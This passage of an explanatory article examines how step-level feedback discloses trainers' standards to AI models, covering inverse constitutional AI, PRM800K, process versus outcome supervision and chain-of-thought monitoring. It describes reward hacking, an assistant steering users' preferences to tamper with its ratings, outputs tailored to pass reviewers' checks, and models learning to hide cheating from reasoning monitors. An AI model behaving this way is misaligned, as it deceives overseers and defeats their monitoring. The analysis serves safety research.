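This guarantee is incomplete, though, because the sums run from each step to the end of the solution. If a habit adds 0.1 to every step score, the sum for the first of ten steps rises by 1.0 and the sum for the last by only 0.1, so early steps gain an advantage. A habit that appears in only some of a group's solutions can also be rewarded.

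### Can researchers read a norm back out of the labels?

Before training on a set of labels, a researcher could try to find out which standards they contain. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, gives a model a written list of principles (the "constitution") and has it judge responses by them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. They started with people's choices between pairs of responses and searched for a short list of principles from which a language model could reproduce those choices. In symbols, they looked for the constitution c that maximises

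agreement(original choices, model's choices given c), with at most n principles in c

A language model first generates principles that would explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies every remaining principle to every pair, either voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method discards principles that are wrong too often or relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. Of those left, the n principles with the best balance of right over wrong votes form the constitution.

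In one test, the researchers generated 30 choices from three known rules, including a preference for cats over dogs and one for lemon over raspberry ice cream. The recovered constitutions often came close to the real rules. This is good evidence that the method can find a norm, but the rules were simple and the choices followed them consistently.

Real preferences are harder to test because a language model already shares many of them and can reproduce the choices without a constitution. The researchers therefore also reversed every choice in a set of human preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices using its own judgment and 66% using a constitution derived from other reversed choices. With about five times as much data, the figures were 34% and 61%. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the text alone wasn't enough to convey the rule.

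Constitutions also captured differences between people. For two users, the constitution derived from each user's choices improved predictions for that user but worked poorly for the other. However, the users had made only 9 and 12 choices, and each constitution was tested on the same choices it was derived from.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tried the method with six language models and three datasets. On average, the constitutions reproduced 64.5% of choices held back for testing, and an improved version reproduced 65.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the remaining choices may have been too inconsistent for any list to predict.

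Very different constitutions can reproduce people's choices about equally well. From the same dataset of conversations, one model produced principles about relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while another produced principles favouring practical advice and responses that invite the user to say more. The first list reproduced 65.7% of held-out choices and the second 66.0%, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either as a description of what people wanted.

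A list of principles is also an incomplete rule, because it doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the whole list with a simple majority vote of the principles. The two agreed only 73.4% of the time, although rewriting vague principles raised this to 78.4%. Individual principles were ambiguous too. When two models both rated a principle as relevant, they agreed about 72% of the time on which response it favoured, while repeated runs of a single model agreed 80.5% of the time.

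Findeis and colleagues warn that their method finds principles that correlate with people's choices but can't show that anyone followed them. One principle it found favoured wordy or redundant responses. Few annotators would have adopted that principle deliberately, but longer responses may often have been better for other reasons. A reward model trained on the same choices could learn the same pattern.

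Asking people for their reasons gives researchers another source of candidates. *Beyond Preferences* takes this approach and then tests how well each principle predicts the choices. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) scores a principle by

accuracy = correct predictions / (relevant choices + α)

where α reduces the score of principles with little evidence. If α were 5, a principle that was right in four out of four cases would score 0.44, and one that was right in 80 out of 100 would score 0.76. People's stated reasons may still not be the real ones, and a high score can't settle that.

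### A test on PRM800K

No published study seems to have recovered a trainer's norms from step labels in this way. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises PRMs for giving scores without reasons, but its method derives step rewards from a written rubric rather than inferring a rubric from labels.

PRM800K would suit such a study because OpenAI published its labeling instructions along with the labels. Researchers could hide the instructions from a language model, have it suggest principles from some of the labels, and test those principles on solutions to other problems. They could then compare the principles with the instructions. A successful set would include the rule against steps that need paper and OpenAI's tolerance of sensible attempts that fail.

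The data already contains useful comparisons, because labellers often rated other possible steps for the same position after finding the first bad step in a phase 2 solution. In the record about 20! and 200,000, the labeller gave −1 to an alternative that proposes a factor tree and then gives a false factorisation, and 0 to one that only proposes the tree. The two ratings show that the labeller objected to the calculation, not the method.

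Because most −1 labels probably mark real errors, the principle "reject false steps" could score high overall by itself. The study would therefore need to report separate results for true steps that labellers rejected, and for how labellers chose between 0 and 1 for the steps they accepted.

OpenAI's instructions might also be in the language model's own training data. As a control, researchers could relabel the same steps by an invented rule, such as rejecting any step with two calculations, and see whether the method recovers that rule. If the method recovered OpenAI's rules but not the invented one, the model was probably reproducing OpenAI's rules from its training data.

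Because each record identifies its labeller, researchers could also derive a separate list for each person. If two labellers have different standards, each person's list should predict that person's new labels better than the other person's list does. Random mistakes wouldn't produce this pattern. Researchers could use the shared quality-control solutions to compare labellers on identical steps, though OpenAI's screening may have left few differences to detect.

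Finally, the researchers could repeat the procedure with a PRM's scores in place of the human labels. If a principle explained the scores but not the labels, the PRM had probably added it. If several lists of principles explained the labels equally well, the researchers could collect new labels for steps where those lists predict different labels.

### Following a norm, stating it and attributing it

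A policy may learn the intended norm without being able to describe it or knowing where it came from, as OpenAI's rule about paper illustrates.

| Ability | What a model would do |
|---|---|
| Behaving by the norm | Write out its algebra so that a reader doesn't need paper |
| Stating the norm | Explain, when asked, that a reader should be able to check each step quickly |
| Attributing the norm | Explain that the people who trained it rejected steps that were hard to check |

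A process reward model (PRM) that outputs only scores can at most follow a norm, by scoring steps as the norm requires; it cannot state the norm. A policy could state the norm without following it, perhaps because its training data included advice on mathematical writing.

Models can sometimes state a rule they have seen only through examples. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on distances between real cities and a place given a name such as "City 50337". No training example identified the place, and every real city in the examples was at least 2,000 km from it. Afterwards, the model could often answer that City 50337 was Paris and name a food people eat there, without seeing the examples again or writing out any reasoning.

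In another task, the model saw inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions, with about 5,000 relevant examples for each. It could then write definitions for some of them, such as x + 14, but failed on others. Models also learned from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased. That task is the closest to learning from raters who make mistakes, because no single example reveals the rule. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks used to compare them, but results were unreliable for complex rules, and a reasoning norm is less precise than any of the rules tested.

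In 2025, Betley and colleagues extended this from facts to a model's own habits. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that they found models could describe a behaviour learned from examples without being trained to report on themselves. The later paper produced the effect with a very small adjustment to a model's weights. It also found that the ability was domain-specific, so a model that can describe one trained habit may not be able to describe another.

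An accurate self-description doesn't prove that a model has special knowledge of itself. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same records, which suggests that they had some self-knowledge. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when models received only a description of a situation, their statements about what they would do barely predicted what they did, with a correlation of 0.04. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.24. The models seemed to be describing how AI systems generally behave. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour.

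These findings are compatible. The successful experiments trained models on many examples of one narrow pattern and then asked about that pattern. A model trained to reason using step labels has also learned many other habits, and when asked about its standards, it may give the answer almost any model would give. To show that a model was stating its own trainer's norm, researchers could train two copies on labels from trainers with different norms and ask both the same question. Only differences between their answers would be evidence that the labels had taught them something they could state.

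Attribution has the least evidence. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they meet later, an ability that attribution would also require. Researchers could test attribution directly by first teaching a model that one fictional laboratory rejects unexplained steps and another rejects only false ones. They would then train the model on step labels that fit one of the laboratories and ask it which laboratory had produced them.

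A model could also describe its reward accurately and still be wrong about its trainers' standards. The policy that learned to answer every problem with one empty sentence might correctly attribute its high score to avoiding mistakes. But if it concluded that its trainers wanted solutions with no mathematics, it would be mistaking a flaw in the reward for their standard.

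## Is it good or bad that training discloses the trainer's standards?

A model that has learned what its trainers accept could use that knowledge to reason as they want, or only to write text that passes their checks. Researchers who favour step-level feedback hope for better reasoning, while those who would keep human standards away from a system worry that it will learn to pass the checks. Most of them have argued about whether people should judge a model's reasoning at all, but their arguments also apply to disclosure because such judgments usually disclose something about the judge.

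### The case for showing a model human standards

People often trust a result because they understand the process that produced it. *Supervise process, not outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), an essay for the research organisation Ought, gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes deploy. The essay recommends building AI systems that people can trust for the same reason.

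One of its two main arguments is that many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, produce no outcome in time to learn from. A trainer can still divide the work into short tasks and judge each one. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, for example, a system might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that were not and summarise the others. A person can judge each step without waiting to see what the supplements do. Without outcomes to check against, the trainer's standards are the only available feedback, so disclosing them is the purpose of the training.

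The other argument is that a system can't game an outcome measure if nobody uses one. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that capable systems trained on outcomes will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task well.

Lightman and colleagues took up this argument in 2023, writing that step feedback directly rewards an acceptable chain of thought, while outcome feedback rewards a proxy for it, conveys less precise preferences and is harder to scrutinise. Their point about precision is sound, since an answer key contains nothing about standards of reasoning. But a precise signal can misrepresent what the trainer wants. For example, OpenAI's labellers distinguished steps that made progress from steps that didn't, but the final scoring dropped the distinction.

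The "negative alignment tax" that Lightman and colleagues reported mattered for adoption, because developers under pressure to release the most capable model may not use a safer method that performs worse. They didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. OpenAI said in its announcement that if it did, process supervision might offer "the best of both worlds". DeepSeek's later decision to train without a PRM suggests that the advantage may not carry over to large-scale reinforcement learning.

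Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind added two arguments, which they described as "yet to be empirically validated". One is that raters approve steps they can follow, so training on their verdicts should favour reasoning that people understand, while training on outcomes may favour any strategy that works, however obscure. The researchers' own evidence for this is weak. When they trained an imitation policy further on final answers, its trace error rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

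They also caution that a model's written steps don't necessarily represent its internal reasoning, most of which happens in the neural network's activations. A trainer who rewards "human-endorsed" reasoning is therefore rewarding written steps that people endorse.

### Why judging single steps could prevent tampering

DeepMind's other argument concerns tampering, in which a system influences its own feedback to get a higher reward. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that steers its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, so that they report more satisfaction later. With invented ratings between 0 and 1, its choice might look like this:

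| Suggestion | Rating now | Average of the next ten ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the user with the task | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| Steers the user's preferences | 0.7 | 0.9 | 9.7 |

Training that maximises total satisfaction favours steering, while training that rewards each suggestion only for its own rating favours helping. Steering could still happen in the second case, but its later effects would not earn a reward.

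The alternative is to watch for tampering and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for tampering people can detect, and that it is hard to tell whether a system has changed what its users want. Developers might fix the obvious cases and leave the subtle ones.

A related proposal is called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", which *Thoughts on process based supervision* treats as another name for the same idea. The optimisation is myopic because each action is rewarded only according to the judge's verdict on that action, though the judge may consider where the action is likely to lead.

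Step scores provide this protection only if a step earns no credit for later scores. DeepMind's reinforcement learning met this condition by treating each step as a separate episode. VeriGate credits a step with its own score and all the scores that follow. That does no obvious harm in mathematics, where an early line can't change the judge's preferences, but it would again reward the assistant in the example for steering.

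The argument also doesn't cover steps that mislead the rater when they are judged. These steps earn their reward immediately, and they may be easier for a system to write the more it knows about its raters.

### Designs that avoid modelling people

That concern led some researchers to suggest that advanced systems should learn as little as possible about people. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued for this in *Thoughts on Human Models*. (Kumar, then at DeepMind, later worked on the study by Uesato and colleagues.) They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns about how people think or judge, such as an accurate prediction of which proposals people will approve. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate a result with limited time and information.

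The main example is a system that designs a city's transit network. Its owners test it on invented cities and review the designs. If the system knows only about transit, the fact that a design looks good is strong evidence that it is good. If the system also knows what reviewers look for, the design may look good because the system catered to them.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of approved designs are good. If the system learns what impresses reviewers, and they start approving 60% of its bad designs, only 60% of approved designs are good. Approval is now much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

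Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem as a rise in the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgment used to audit them. Disclosure is also a form of mutual information, and it gives a system some of what it would need to tailor its work to an audit. For instance, OpenAI's step labels reflect a limit of about 30 seconds per check. A policy that had learned this limit could favour steps that look easy to check but contain mistakes that take longer than 30 seconds to notice.

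They also worry about faulty implementation. If a bug leads a system to manipulate people or hide its activity, a good model of people will help it succeed. Even a bug as simple as a reversed sign in its objective would be more dangerous if the objective described human preferences than if it described solving puzzles.

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a design along these lines, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Human step labels would undermine this, since even a label on a line of algebra can carry information about the person who checked it.

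The objection carries less weight for today's language models, though, because they must have learned most of what they know about people from human-written text before receiving this feedback. Lightman and colleagues started with models pretrained on general text, then tuned them on a much smaller amount of mathematical text, including about 880 million tokens of free-form discussion, before training reward models. PRM800K's roughly 800,000 labels have three possible values each, so they can carry at most about 1.3 million bits, the size of a plain-text file of 160,000 characters.

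This reply is strong when applied to people in general but weaker when applied to a particular trainer. A model may already have learned from pretraining that some readers demand a reason for every inference and others don't. But a few well-chosen labels could reveal which kind of reader decides its reward, and that may be more useful for passing a check.

Another reply is that step feedback doesn't require a human judge, because a proof assistant can check steps by published rules. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly write that methods built around human feedback might still work with an independent algorithm in its place. But a substitute can perform worse. When Uesato and colleagues labelled steps with a program that compared intermediate results, final-answer error was 15.9%, against 14.1% with a PRM trained on human labels.

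An algorithm would not keep out all information about people either. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever designed them, and that useful tasks are hard to specify without referring to what people want. Avoiding human models entirely also means losing the safeguard of having people supervise a system's reasoning, because the system will probably learn something about its supervisors.

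Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should decide early whether a system will model people. In their view, a system should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and otherwise not at all. A developer who starts with a language model has already chosen to model people. Withholding step labels still keeps some details about the trainer from the model, but it can't produce the kind of system Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, which might learn in computer-generated worlds instead.

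### Do human norms limit what a system can discover?

DeepSeek's reason for leaving R1-Zero's reasoning unsupervised was that patterns defined by humans might limit exploration. In one sense they must. If S is the set of all possible solutions and S_N contains only those that norm N accepts, then

best result in S_N ≤ best result in S

A norm that excludes some solutions can't improve the best one available, and it may exclude that one. But training rarely finds the best solution, and a norm can help it find a good one sooner. Whether human norms limit a system's performance in practice depends on which effect is larger.

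Some history supports DeepSeek. Stuhlmüller and Byun, who favour supervising the process, concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure. They note that end-to-end systems overtook earlier vision and language systems that had more human-designed structure. They also cite MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. However, those games have clear winners, and a program can play them as many times as needed.

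R1-Zero's success shows that training can work without human judgments of individual steps, but not that such judgments would have limited its performance. DeepSeek's other results are mixed. The finished R1 slightly outscored R1-Zero on the AIME despite its human-styled reasoning, but the language reward slightly reduced performance.

DeepMind's experiments allow a closer comparison because some policies were trained to imitate thousands of human-written solutions, while others were given only five. The table shows each policy's final-answer error when it wrote a single solution, always choosing the most likely next token.

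| Further training | Five example solutions | Imitation of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 41.1% |
| Final answers | 36.4% | 35.0% |
| ORM rewards | 31.5% | 31.2% |

Imitation gave the policy a large head start, which almost disappeared after reinforcement learning with an ORM. Imitation did not leave the policy worse off. But the people writing the solutions could easily solve these grade-school problems, so the experiment would not have revealed a limit set by human ability. A better test would use problems whose most effective methods are unfamiliar to the raters.

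Uesato and colleagues accept that such limits exist. A program can improve a computer chip's layout by measuring its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision would take detailed expertise. They conclude that process feedback can compete with outcome feedback in general only if human understanding improves too, for example through training for raters or AI systems that help them judge.

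Whether a norm discourages unusual methods also depends on its content. OpenAI tolerates reasonable attempts that fail, which leaves room for such methods. A rubric that awards most of its points for matching a standard outline is much more likely to discourage them. A rule about explanation may restrict discovery least, because a solver can find an answer by any method and explain it afterwards.

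Trainers who combine the two kinds of feedback must also decide which takes priority. Qiu and colleagues' reward for data-analysis agents puts the outcome first, so an unusual method that works earns more than a conventional one that fails. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe the opposite order for a system that advises a business. People first approve the actions that look good in advance, and a model that predicts long-term results then chooses among those that look about equally good. This order could exclude a brilliant action that nobody understands, along with a harmful one that scores well. Putting outcomes first makes sense when the trainer trusts the outcome measure, as with an exact numerical answer, but is harder to defend for business returns.

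### Leaving private reasoning ungraded

The models in the 2023 experiments wrote one text that was both their working and their solution. Many newer models first reason at length in a chain of thought and then write a separate answer for the user. Developers can monitor that chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but this use conflicts with grading it.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour and can teach the model to hide those intentions. OpenAI therefore advised developers against strongly optimising the chain of thought, at least until someone finds a way to do it without this drawback.

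The formula for the policy at which reinforcement learning aims helps to explain the advice. Let z be the private reasoning and y everything the grader sees, including the answer and any actions. If the reward depends only on y, then

π_new(z | x, y) = π_base(z | x, y)

In this ideal case, training can make a rewarded answer more likely, along with the reasoning that leads to it. But among the responses that reach that answer, the proportion with candid rather than evasive reasoning stays the same.

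Suppose a model cheats on a test, and its reasoning admits the cheating ten times as often as it conceals it. If the grader sees only the result, the ratio stays at ten to one. If the grader also subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the reasoning admits to cheating, and β is 3, the odds of an admission fall by a factor of about 20, so concealed cheating becomes twice as common as admitted cheating. Cheating may become rarer overall, but a monitor that relies on admissions will miss most of the cheating that remains.

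OpenAI has since included this separation in its guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning and that they penalise attempts to exploit a test environment. A trainer who follows these guidelines discloses its standards for the model's actions but not its judgment of the model's reasoning.

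A developer can break this rule by accident. OpenAI reported that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models, and presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis. Some accidental grading may therefore do little damage, which is compatible with OpenAI's warning about strong pressure.

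Monitoring would also be of little use if ordinary reinforcement learning made the reasoning unreadable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that training at the largest scales of the time did not appear to do this to a meaningful extent, and that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. These results may not hold for later models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now evaluates how well monitors can read a model's behaviour both during training and before deployment.

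OpenAI's position in 2023 seems to be the reverse of this, since Lightman and colleagues saw step feedback's direct reward for the chain of thought as an advantage. But they were concerned that a model would exploit outcomes used as a proxy for good reasoning, while the later concern is that a model will exploit written reasoning used as a proxy for its actual reasoning. Their experiments could not have shown the later problem, because they never trained the policy on the step scores.

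The two positions are compatible if trainers apply step feedback only to the solution written for a reader, and not to the private reasoning. A student needs an explanation with valid, clear steps, and raters can grade it as strictly as they like. DeepSeekMath-V2's rubric, for example, grades finished proofs. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that a separate model could summarise the private reasoning or remove unsuitable content for users who want to see it, so the original needn't meet the standards of a published text.

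A drawback of this separation is that step feedback on the solution won't directly correct a lucky guess or an invalid step in the private chain of thought, which can contain either even if the solution is flawless. The separation may also be incomplete, because the same network writes both texts, and habits it learns for the solution could spread to the reasoning. DeepSeek accepted more direct pressure on the reasoning when it trained R1, since the language and safety rewards both covered the reasoning.

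### Aims that favour disclosure or withholding

A trainer's choice depends on what the feedback is for and who will read the result.

| Aim | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a solution to a student | Disclose | The student needs steps that meet a human standard |
| Answer questions that users can't check alone | Disclose | Users need to see sources and reasons they can assess |
| Work on tasks with no timely outcome | Disclose | The trainer has no other feedback to give |
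| Let outsiders criticise the trainer's standards | Disclose | They need to know the rules that raters applied |
| Find new methods where answers are easy to check | Withhold, at least at first | Raters may reject valid steps they don't recognise |
| Monitor private reasoning for misbehaviour | Withhold | Grading could teach the model to conceal it |
| Audit a finished system | Withhold | A system that knows the checks can prepare for them |

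Several of these aims can apply to the same system. A company might train a model on a published rubric for its written solutions, leave its private reasoning ungraded, and have a separate group test the model on criteria that weren't used in training. Kumar and Garrabrant compare an audit to an exam. A good mark shows that a student knows the subject if they studied it, but a student who practised on past papers may only have learned to pass.

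But hidden criteria don't stay fully independent. If a system fails the audit and its developers retrain it until it passes, they select for systems that satisfy the auditors, even if no grader shows the model the criteria. The same happens if developers keep adjusting the training until a monitor that reads private reasoning stops raising alarms. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than direct training on human judgments, because it acts once for each new version of a system, not at every training step.
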